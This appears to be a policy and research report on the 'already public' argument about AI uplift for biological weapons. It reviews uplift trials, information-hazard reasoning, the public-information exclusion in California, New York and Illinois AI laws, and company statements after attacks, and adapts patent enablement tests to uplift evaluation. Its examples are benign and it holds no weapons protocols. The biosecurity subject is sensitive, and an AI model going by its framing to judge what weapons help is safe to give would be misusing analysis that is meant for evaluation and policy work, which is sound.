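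Two common reassurances about AI and biological weapons are that the information is already public and that novices lack the tacit knowledge to use it. The second weakens the first, because information that people can't use has not yet enabled them to do anything. Together they justify confidence only if models can't supply what public sources leave out, and models can increasingly supply the kind of advice that an expert could give over the telephone.

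## The argument that the information is already online

Some people argue that companies shouldn't restrict what their models tell users about dangerous subjects, because anyone can look the information up. They say a refusal won't stop someone planning an attack, who will use a search engine instead, but will get in the way of students, doctors and safety officers who ask similar questions for good reasons.

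The argument that refusing stops nobody, because the information is already online, is right for most subjects. For weapons, a lot depends on whether refusing stops nobody or just very few people. Suppose a model receives a million questions about a subject, and ten come from people who mean harm. If nine of those ten would find the answer elsewhere, refusing every question stops one person and turns away 999,990 legitimate users. If each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of a legitimate user's time, the total cost is about $1 million. Refusing is worthwhile only if stopping that one person prevents more than that in expected harm. It usually wouldn't, but refusing would break even if that person had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster.

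### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues gave the argument a more careful form. Under their framework, anyone who thinks downloadable models make some kind of misuse worse should first identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without those models. The remaining steps are to give evidence that the models add risk, assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Their example of a model that merely duplicates an existing risk is one that provides biological information available on Wikipedia.

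They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2.

The simple argument is better when it also accounts for defences. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model can make fraud easier to attempt without making it much more successful.

Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two examples. In early 2024, they judged that downloadable models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgment assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged the added risk considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but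 models tuned to produce images of a specific person made it much easier for non-experts. The second example counts against the simple argument, because the added risk was considerable even though an older tool could already produce the same harm.

### What the 2024 evidence supported

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with having the internet. A US government commission had reached a similar view in January 2024, on the grounds that language models provided no information beyond what was already online.

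Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies, three of which compared models against internet access. They wrote that all three had found non-significant increases, but their own table lists the significance of one result as unclear. That result came from Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which reported "minor uplift". The other two, the RAND and OpenAI planning studies, were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The review therefore showed that nobody had established uplift from those models, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

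Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models available at the time and warned readers not to treat it as a dismissal of the risk. That limit was wise, because in later written tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Anthropic, people with models did much better than people with only the internet.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early stage of an attack, and that attackers need skills, materials and a laboratory as well. This part of their review has held up better, and it is consistent with Active Site's trial, in which access to models did not clearly help novices finish the core tasks. The review also cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. Such figures are very rough, and Righetti's later scenario assumes that about 430,000 people could make a virus even before the AI advance.

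### Five facts on five websites

Public facts are often scattered across many sources, some of them wrong, and a model can assemble them into one corrected account. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. They were writing about new research, but the comparison also applies to published facts that a particular reader hasn't found.

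Suppose a harmless task requires five facts, all of them online, and a beginner has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the beginner finds all five about 3% of the time (1 in 32). A model that supplies one fact raises this to about 6%, and one that supplies all five raises it to 100%. A reviewer who looked up each fact separately would find all of them online and might conclude that the model had added nothing.

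Defenders of the argument can reply that people assembled facts in textbooks and review articles long before AI, and that a model's account may contain mistakes. This is a good reply if someone has already published a comparable account, but not if only the separate facts are online.

In United States v. Progressive (1979), the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb by the journalist Howard Morland. Morland said the material came from public sources and interviews. The government argued that it could restrict even public information if compiling it made it dangerous enough.

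Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of Morland's article. He believed that some of its ideas were not public at all, so his ruling didn't depend entirely on the argument about compilation. But he also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to recognize the relevant facts and ask the right questions. Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he didn't expect it to help anyone build one at home.

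About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the government may restrict a compilation of public facts. The case supports both sides of the argument, because the judge accepted that compiling public material can add something, but the ban achieved little once someone else had published.

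### Finding and filtering

A search may return good instructions, outdated ones and wrong ones, and a beginner may be unable to tell them apart. Trained people are better at this, as the Nth Country Experiment showed. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore began testing whether a few young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience could design a nuclear explosive from open literature. By 1967 they had a design on paper that the laboratory considered credible.

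Critics of restrictions can fairly cite this as evidence that public sources were enough for people with the right training. It provides little evidence about people without that training, who might have made no progress with the same library. The physicists could also describe a test and receive simulated results, which a library doesn't provide. They only had to produce a design, not build anything.

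A model's selection of information can be useful to people who can't check it. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often trusted wrong answers but still scored much higher with models. So it is only partly right to reply that a beginner who can't judge a web page can't judge a model's answer either.

### Follow-up questions

Unlike a web page, a model can respond when someone gets stuck, so it can supply some of the advice that published instructions leave out.

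Other people can answer questions too, in online forums or by email, but they may take days to reply, ask why someone wants to know, or report a suspicious request. A company can also monitor conversations with its model, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

In Active Site's trial, the internet-only group couldn't post questions on forums, so it had less help than an ordinary internet user. It still did about as well on the core tasks as the group with models, which is weak evidence that follow-up answers from mid-2025 models made little difference on those tasks.

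### Not knowing what to look for

People can search only for things they have some idea of. Someone who has never heard of a technique won't type its name into a search engine, however many pages describe it.

Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of sharing an easily discovered insight depends on who the attackers are. A few highly sophisticated attackers probably already know it or will soon work it out, so sharing it helps other people more than it helps them. Publicizing it can be risky if the attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have reached it alone. The "already online" argument is therefore stronger when the potential attacker is a state weapons programme than when it is a lone beginner.

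A user who doesn't know which technique they need can describe a goal or a problem to a model and ask what to try. The model may then name a technique, which makes even an ordinary search much more useful. If the user already knows the name, they could have put it into a search engine, so the model's answer probably adds less. A company that wants to refuse as few legitimate questions as possible should consider how much the user already knows, as well as whether the answer is in print.

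### Attention, and the cost of secrecy

Repeating public information can also draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they considered such weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda later started a biological weapons programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism. In both cases, the attention came from governments' public statements, not from instructions.

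A chatbot's private answer to someone who has already asked about a subject publicizes very little, so these examples don't show that such answers are dangerous. A model that picks out one option in response to a vague question is closer to the examples, because it directs the user's attention to that option.

If a user asks about ten techniques and the model refuses to discuss only one, the refusal can also reveal which technique the company considers most dangerous. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that public outcry over research can show attackers what experts fear. A company could hide the signal by refusing all ten questions, but it would then turn away more legitimate users.

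Secrecy can also make people less safe. In 2013, researchers who thought they had discovered a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known, which limited how many groups could work on finding one. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing treatment worked. Lewis and colleagues recommend options between full openness and full secrecy, such as checking who gets access. One example is Anthropic's decision to give approved biomedical organizations a less restricted version of its model.

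They also accept the main premise of the "already online" argument, that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available information already provides. They disagree with the simple version of the argument about what counts as an addition, and for whom.

### The exclusion in three state laws

Legislators have written a version of the argument into AI law. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical,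 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" and the public source isn't itself a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same exclusion. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028.

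The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the exclusion among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. An earlier bill that the governor vetoed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, had a different version of the exclusion.

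| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be able to get the information? | "An ordinary person" | Not stated |
| How accessible must it be? | "Reasonably" | Not stated |
| Must the form be similar? | Not stated | "Substantially similar" |
| Which AI sources don't count? | Very large models and their derivatives | All foundation models |

### What each phrase leaves open

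The exclusion applies to "information that a frontier model outputs". A model can also act, for example by running a design program, and the exclusion doesn't obviously cover risks from such actions. The laws also don't specify how much output to compare with public sources at once. In the example with five facts, each fact would qualify for the exclusion separately, but the complete account might not. If developers may divide an answer into single sentences, the exclusion could cover almost anything a model learned from public text.

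The three laws don't say who must be able to access information for it to be "publicly accessible". SB 1047 specified an ordinary person, who probably couldn't get much from a specialist journal and might not find it at all. Without that phrase, a developer could argue that a journal article counts as long as some expert could find it. Patent courts apply a similar standard, under which even one catalogued thesis can be public. The three laws also don't say whether information behind a paywall counts, or when the information must have been public. If a model gives an answer in March and a journal publishes the same method in June, a developer might claim the exclusion in July.

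The phrase "in a substantially similar form" limits the exclusion the most. If only the facts had to match, the legislature wouldn't have needed the word "form", and courts generally try to give every word of a statute some meaning. The better reading is therefore that a clear set of steps is not substantially similar to the twenty papers it came from. It is harder to say whether a plain-language explanation of a single technical article is similar enough. The facts and their order might be the same, but a beginner might understand the explanation and not the article.

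The last phrase, "from a source other than a foundation model", stops companies from justifying their models by pointing to one another's. Because the definition of a foundation model has no minimum size, even a small downloadable model doesn't count as a public source. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a model too small for the law to cover. The newer wording keeps each release from looking harmless by comparison with the last, and it brings the legal baseline closer to what a group with internet access but no AI could do.

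It is still unclear how to treat AI-written text on an ordinary website. If someone posts a model's answer on a blog, the source could be either the blog or the model. Treating the model as the source is more sensible, because otherwise a model's own output could create the exclusion. But a developer often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a page.

None of the three laws defines these phrases, and no regulator appears to have published guidance on them. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of SB 53's definitions, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them. Annual reports in New York from 2028 and in Illinois from 2029 may recommend changes to any part of the other two laws.

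Summaries can make the exclusion look broader than it is. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as covering harm from information that is already publicly available, without mentioning that the information must be available in a similar form and from a source other than a foundation model. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, includes the condition about form but not the one about the source.

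The exclusion narrows the risks that companies must assess and report, but it doesn't give them general immunity if a model's answer contributes to harm. Companies initially decide for themselves whether a risk falls within it. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the exclusion's wording is so open, a company that read it broadly might well qualify for that exception. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and the auditors could be the first outsiders to examine how a company has applied the exclusion.

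### What companies have said after incidents

OpenAI has used a looser form of the argument after violent incidents. TechSpot reported that after an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, the company said ChatGPT had given the man responsible "information already publicly available on the internet" along with warnings. The Las Vegas Review-Journal printed the same statement with comments from an expert named Wallach, who doubted AI companies' broader claim that their products will do far more good than harm.

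In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT's answers contained "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and that it had not encouraged anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). She also pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). Uthmeier said that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

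Waters and Uthmeier addressed different questions. Whether the information was available elsewhere affects how much difference ChatGPT made. It matters less for blame, because a person who knowingly helps with a crime usually can't escape responsibility by showing that someone else would have helped. The helper's knowledge often matters more. When OpenAI was sued over the shooting, another spokesman repeated the statement about public sources, according to PBS. In court, the company also argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

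The state laws' exclusion wouldn't settle this case, since the shooting was far below their threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's statement is also broader than the exclusion, because it refers only to where people could find the information, not whether they could find it in a similar form.

After The New York Times reported on biosecurity experts' conversations with chatbots, AI companies said their tools don't provide enough information to cause real-world harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. This is different from arguing that the information is already online. Evidence for the companies' claim would have to come from trials with users, because it concerns what users could do with the answers, while showing that the information was already public requires a search.

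Such a search can make the information seem easier to find than it is if a company's staff read the model's answer first, because they then know which terms to look up. Anyone who has read the words "reverse pipetting" can find the manufacturer's advice in seconds, but a beginner wouldn't know to search for them. A fair test would give searchers only what the user knew before asking the model, then record how many of them found an equally useful account and how long it took.

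## Judging an uplift result with the patent test

When a company responds to a worrying result by saying the information is already public, an evaluator could check that claim the way patent examiners and judges check old documents, by establishing what the document enabled, for whom and when. The steps, the table of factors and the judgements about what carries over to uplift evaluation are this report's own inferences from the patent rules, and nobody has tested whether two evaluators who followed them would agree.

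### From the act to the model

Active Site's cell culture task is a harmless example, because laboratories everywhere do it routinely. An evaluator would first define the act as precisely as a patent claim does. "Growing human cells" is too vague, since it covers keeping cells alive overnight and maintaining them for months. Hong and colleagues counted a participant as successful after three consecutive transfers of the cells to fresh containers, with more than 85% of the cells alive. They also recorded an easier milestone, one transfer with more than 70% alive. A web page might enable a beginner to reach the milestone but not to finish the task, so the evaluator needs a separate finding for each.

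The evaluator then describes the reader. All the participants in this trial were novices, but in the internet-only group, those who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Another laboratory's novices might therefore do much better or worse with the same sources, so a finding should report such measurements along with the label "novice".

Dating the public record is harder for an evaluator than for a patent court, which uses the filing date. Courts may come to assume that a skilled reader on that date has AI tools. According to Venable's *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025), they had not directly addressed how such tools affect enablement. If courts do assume this, an evaluator who copied the legal reader would include AI, the thing being tested, in the baseline. The evaluator therefore has to depart from the law and specify the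 public record on a given date, without AI. For the cell culture task, that means the ordinary web in the summer of 2025.

The evaluator also has to show that this reader could have found the material. A court would count a thesis in one library's catalogue even if no participant would have come across it. An uplift trial can provide better evidence. Active Site recorded participants' searches throughout, so an analyst could list the pages and videos that successful people in the internet-only group used and check how many others found them. Videos belong on the list because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In patent law too, a picture alone can enable an article if it shows all the claimed features and how they fit together (USPTO, *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required*).

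Next, the evaluator weighs the eight Wands factors to judge whether this reader could have done the task with a reasonable amount of trial and error. Finally, the evaluator finds out what changed when people also had the model, a step that has no equivalent in patent law.

### The eight factors as evidence

| Wands factor | What it becomes in an uplift report | Evidence that would fill it |
| --- | --- | --- |
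| Quantity of experimentation | The attempts, hours and money the reader needs | Logs of every attempt, including those of people who never succeed |
| Direction or guidance | How much of the task public instructions cover | Timed searches by people who have not seen the model's answer |
| Working examples | Whether similar people have done the task from public sources alone | Successes in the internet-only group |
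| Nature of the invention | Which skills the task needs, and how much of it is manual | A list of steps, reviewed by practitioners from each field involved |
| State of the prior art | What was public on the chosen date | A dated list of sources that marks AI-written pages |
| Relative skill | Who the reader is | Participants' training, test scores and previous laboratory work |
| Predictability | How reliably a correct attempt succeeds | Repeated attempts by trained staff, with failures included |
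| Breadth of the claims | How much the finding covers | A list of the tasks in question and the share that evaluators tested |

Agilent v. Synthego, the gene-editing case, shows how a few measurements can fill several rows. According to Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the patent office's board noted that only 7 of the roughly 250 guide RNAs Agilent tested failed to cut DNA. The inventors could make a guide RNA in about a day and finished the project in about a year. The board relied partly on these figures to conclude that the field was predictable and that a reader would not have needed undue experimentation.

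Agilent's *Application to Justice Roberts for an Extension of Time* (2025) describes the same work as "systematic and painstaking" and says that nobody could have predicted which modifications would work. A success rate of about 97% is hard to reconcile with that, unless Agilent mostly tested modifications it already had reason to think would work. Uplift evaluators who report a success rate should therefore explain how they chose the attempts.

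The USPTO treats the eight factors as an open-ended list, so evaluators could add rows, but they shouldn't combine the rows into a score. Two evaluators could agree on the data and still reach opposite conclusions, as the two sides did in Wands, and they would have no appeals court to decide between them. But if they set out their evidence under the same headings, a company or regulator could at least see whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much experimentation is reasonable.

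### Enabled either way, but 13.6 points apart

In the internet-only group, 42 of 76 people succeeded at cell culture, typically in four attempts. Courts have accepted far more work than that. Freilich's *Irreplicable Patents*, an article about unreliable experiments in patents, cites an offshore drilling case in which three years of experimentation was not undue. More than half of these novices did the task within eight weeks, so trained cell biologists with the same sources almost certainly could too. Public sources and an equipped laboratory had therefore arguably enabled the task already. The 34 failures don't change this, because the legal test concerns trained readers.

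In the group with models, 53 of 77 people succeeded. A patent court would reach the same verdict for both groups, so a report that gave only the verdicts would show no effect from the models. The success rates do show a difference:

Risk difference = 53/77 − 42/76 = 68.83% − 55.26% = 13.57 percentage points

Risk ratio = 68.83 ÷ 55.26 = 1.25

That is about one extra success for every seven people who had models. The evidence is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 28 better. An evaluator shouldn't report the gain as established, but it would be a worse mistake to report it as zero on the grounds that public sources already enabled the task.

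The main limit of the patent test is that enablement is a threshold, so the test detects a difference in performance only when the model moves people across it. If evaluators call a task enabled when at least a given share of readers succeed, the test misses any rise in the success rate that starts and ends on the same side of that threshold.

| Share who must succeed | Internet only (55.3%) | With models (68.8%) | Apparent effect of the models |
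| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Enabled | Enabled | None |
| 60% | Not enabled | Enabled | They enabled the task |
| 75% | Not enabled | Not enabled | None |

The same thing happens with deadlines. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. If "enabled" meant that half the readers succeed within 38 days, the models would seem to have made the task possible. With a deadline of 30 or 50 days, they would seem to have made no difference. Courts avoid fixed cutoffs, but they still have to give a yes-or-no answer.

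A defender of the patent test could answer that the factors behind the verdict are matters of degree, so an evaluator can compare the groups on each one, such as the number of attempts people needed. That is a good use of the factors, but the comparison comes from the trial, and the word "enabled" adds no information to it.

The patent test's verdict is more useful when the baseline success rate is close to zero. If trained people have repeatedly failed at a task using public sources and some then succeed with a model, a risk ratio is unstable because the baseline is so low. "Not enabled before, enabled now" describes the change better, provided the evaluator also gives the counts.

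### A skilled reader and a novice

A company can conclude little about a beginner from a finding that public sources enable a cell biologist. An evaluator can replace the skilled reader with a novice and still ask the courts' questions, since courts already adjust the reader's skill to the field. But the evaluator can't reuse the courts' answers, because decades of decisions about what is reasonable apply only to trained people. No patent case establishes how many months of experimentation are reasonable for someone who has never held a pipette, or whether learning to hold one counts as experimentation.

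The patent analogy is much closer when the concern is a model helping experts. An evaluator testing whether a model helps experienced virologists can use patent law's skilled reader almost unchanged. If public sources already enabled such people to do a task, the model's main contribution is probably speed or reliability, and the evaluator should measure those instead of counting successes.

A report therefore needs a separate finding for each kind of reader, and the Active Site data can't supply both. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture (P = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference between beginners and experienced people.

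### Who has to show that people could use it

If uplift evaluators borrowed the presumption that publications are enabling, a company could answer any alarming result by citing a paper, and the evaluators would have to prove that people couldn't use the paper. Agilent complained that the presumption lets anyone create prior art out of "untested and unverified pronouncements". AI makes this worse because it can produce the flood of plausible but unreliable text that Crouch fears, and a company could end up citing a page that its own model had written.

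The best defence of the presumption, made in Synthego's brief, is that it shifts only the duty to produce evidence. The board kept the duty of persuasion on Synthego throughout. The board mentioned the presumption but, according to Synthego, based its decision on findings about what chemists could do. On this view, a company's citation would only oblige the evaluator to reply with evidence.

Even this milder version puts the burden of producing evidence on the wrong side. A patent applicant can usually produce evidence more easily than the examiner can. In an uplift dispute, the company is better placed because it has the model, the records of what users ask and usually more money. The same reasoning favours making the company show that the stated reader could have found and used the source. This needn't be expensive. For a standard textbook procedure, a small trial in which most beginners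 succeed might be enough.

Evaluators also have less need for a presumption than courts do. Courts use burdens of proof because they have to decide for one side even when the evidence is poor. An evaluator can report that nobody knows whether people could have used the published material. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, but it will know that the baseline is uncertain.

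### One route or all of them

Inventors must enable everything they claim, while an earlier document needs to enable only one version. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025) calls the separation between these rules the "Amgen firewall". If developers could rely on the rule for earlier documents, they could dismiss all of a model's hundred answers by finding a single textbook page that matched one of them.

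A company that says "all of it is public" is more like Amgen, because it is making a broad claim and should have broad support for it. It doesn't have to find a source for every answer, just as the Supreme Court didn't require inventors to describe every member of a class. A random sample can support a general claim, within limits. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen answers and finds an equally useful public account for each, the share without one could still be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level. Those answers might concern the steps where most people get stuck, so the reviewer should check the hardest steps separately.

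The rule that one version is enough makes sense in uplift evaluations because a person usually needs only one way of doing something. For example, a student can estimate the amount of dye in a soft drink with an instrument, or less precisely by comparing its colour with a row of standards by eye. If a public source already teaches the stated reader one method that is accurate enough, a model that explains the other adds less than the method's novelty suggests. The model may still add something if the new method is easier or cheaper. Developers also have to accept this argument when it counts against them. An attacker needs only one route, so a model that helps with that route can be dangerous even if it is useless for every other.

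### Whether the published method works

Earlier documents can defeat a patent without proof of efficacy. In the Agilent decision, Judge Prost held that some failed examples did not undermine others that the document presented as functional, and the board had evidence that chemists could make guide RNAs that worked. Patently-O overstates the decision when it concludes that speculative disclosures keep their full force even if they turn out to be "fundamentally misconceived". Even so, a rule that accepts a method before anyone has shown its benefits doesn't suit an uplift baseline, because instructions that don't work add nothing to what people can do and may waste weeks of their time.

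The legal rule makes some sense, because carrying out a method is different from getting the hoped-for benefit. The same distinction helps in a laboratory. A participant may follow a published cell culture procedure correctly and end up with dead cells because the procedure is bad. An evaluator who records only the dead cells will blame the participant's lack of skill. Recording both the steps and the result would show where the problem was.

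An evaluator with an internet-only group doesn't need a rule about efficacy, because bad instructions lower that group's success rate. But a reviewer who judges the baseline from documents alone needs evidence that someone has used the method successfully, preferably someone other than its author.

### Judging from paper

Freilich cites estimates that patent examiners spend an average of 18 hours on each patent. To investigate how reliable the experiments in patents are, Freilich took a random sample of 500 from the life sciences, half from granted patents and half from applications. Freilich scored them with a checklist from the journal *Nature* and compared the results with earlier studies of scientific papers.

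| What the text reported | Experiments in patents | Experiments in papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample size | 62% | More than 70% |
| Random assignment | 12% | About 15% |
| Blinding | 4% | About 20% |
| Statistical analysis | 63% | More than 90% |

Among the 250 applications, those with worse experiments were not significantly more likely to face a rejection for lack of enablement (p = 0.3) or significantly less likely to become patents (p = 0.9). Freilich concludes that examiners don't assess whether experiments are repeatable, that most patented inventions in the life sciences probably don't work, and that perhaps up to 90% of the experiments would fail if someone repeated them.

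The 90% figure comes from attempts to repeat published research, not from tests of patents. Freilich didn't repeat any of the experiments, and acknowledges that checklist scores can't be converted into a failure rate. The scores do seem to reflect how well people did the experiments, not just how lawyers wrote them up, because patents on approved drugs scored better and the choice of law firm made no difference. But a failure to repeat an experiment doesn't always matter for enablement. A chemist may still be able to make a compound from the patent even if it turns out not to shrink tumours.

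The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the patent office can accept a description without effectively checking the experiments behind it. Freilich also cites a survey that asked researchers about the most recent patent they had read in their field. In every field, fewer than 45% thought they could recreate the invention. The survey collected opinions rather than results of actual attempts, but these researchers are the kind of people inventors are supposed to write for.

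If a judgement that public sources enable a task rests only on documents and expert opinion, it is therefore weak evidence that people can do the task. Expert forecasts of the results of Active Site's trial were far too high, even though the question was precise.

Judging from documents still has two advantages. Reviewers can finish before a company releases its model, and they can consider an entire dangerous process, whereas a trial has to use harmless proxy tasks. Courts also use experimental results when they have them, as in Wands and Agilent, so the legal method allows evaluators to combine document review with trials.

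One way to combine them would be to test the reviewers. Before a trial of a proxy task, the reviewers would read the public sources and predict what percentage of the internet-only group will succeed. If they predict 80% for cell culture and 55% succeed, a company should be wary of their opinion that anyone can already do a more dangerous task. If their predictions are accurate across several proxy tasks, their judgement deserves more weight where no trial is possible.

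### What a written finding should state

The parts of patent law that carry over best are those that require people to be specific. An evaluator can use a dated baseline, a stated reader, evidence under each factor, and the rule that a broad claim needs broad support. The evaluator should not adopt the presumption of enablement or the rule on efficacy, and should never substitute a verdict of "enabled" for the measured difference.

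A written finding on the cell culture task might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the cell culture task |
| --- | --- |
| Act and pass mark | Keep human cells growing through three consecutive transfers, with more than 85% alive |
| Reader | A novice with at most two weeks of hands-on experience, usually an undergraduate |
| Conditions | Working alone in an equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions |
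| Public record | The ordinary web from June to August 2025, without AI and without posting on forums |
| Model | Models of mid-2025 from three companies, without classifiers that block dangerous requests |
| Result without the model | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Result with the model | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Difference | 13.6 percentage points, 95% interval from about −2 to 28; risk ratio 1.25 |
| What public sources already allowed | More than half of novices succeeded, so trained people almost certainly could |
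| Type of evidence | A randomized trial whose assessors did not know who had used a model |
| What the finding does not cover | Later models, other tasks, or setting up a laboratory |
| What would change it | A larger trial, or one with newer models |

The last row matters because models and search engines change faster than anyone can run trials. Freilich proposes that the patent office collect results obtained after a patent is filed, so that a later failure to repeat an experiment is recorded with the patent. Evaluators could do the same with uplift findings. If a company cites a 2025 finding in support of a 2027 release, readers should be able to see every later trial of the same task alongside that finding.
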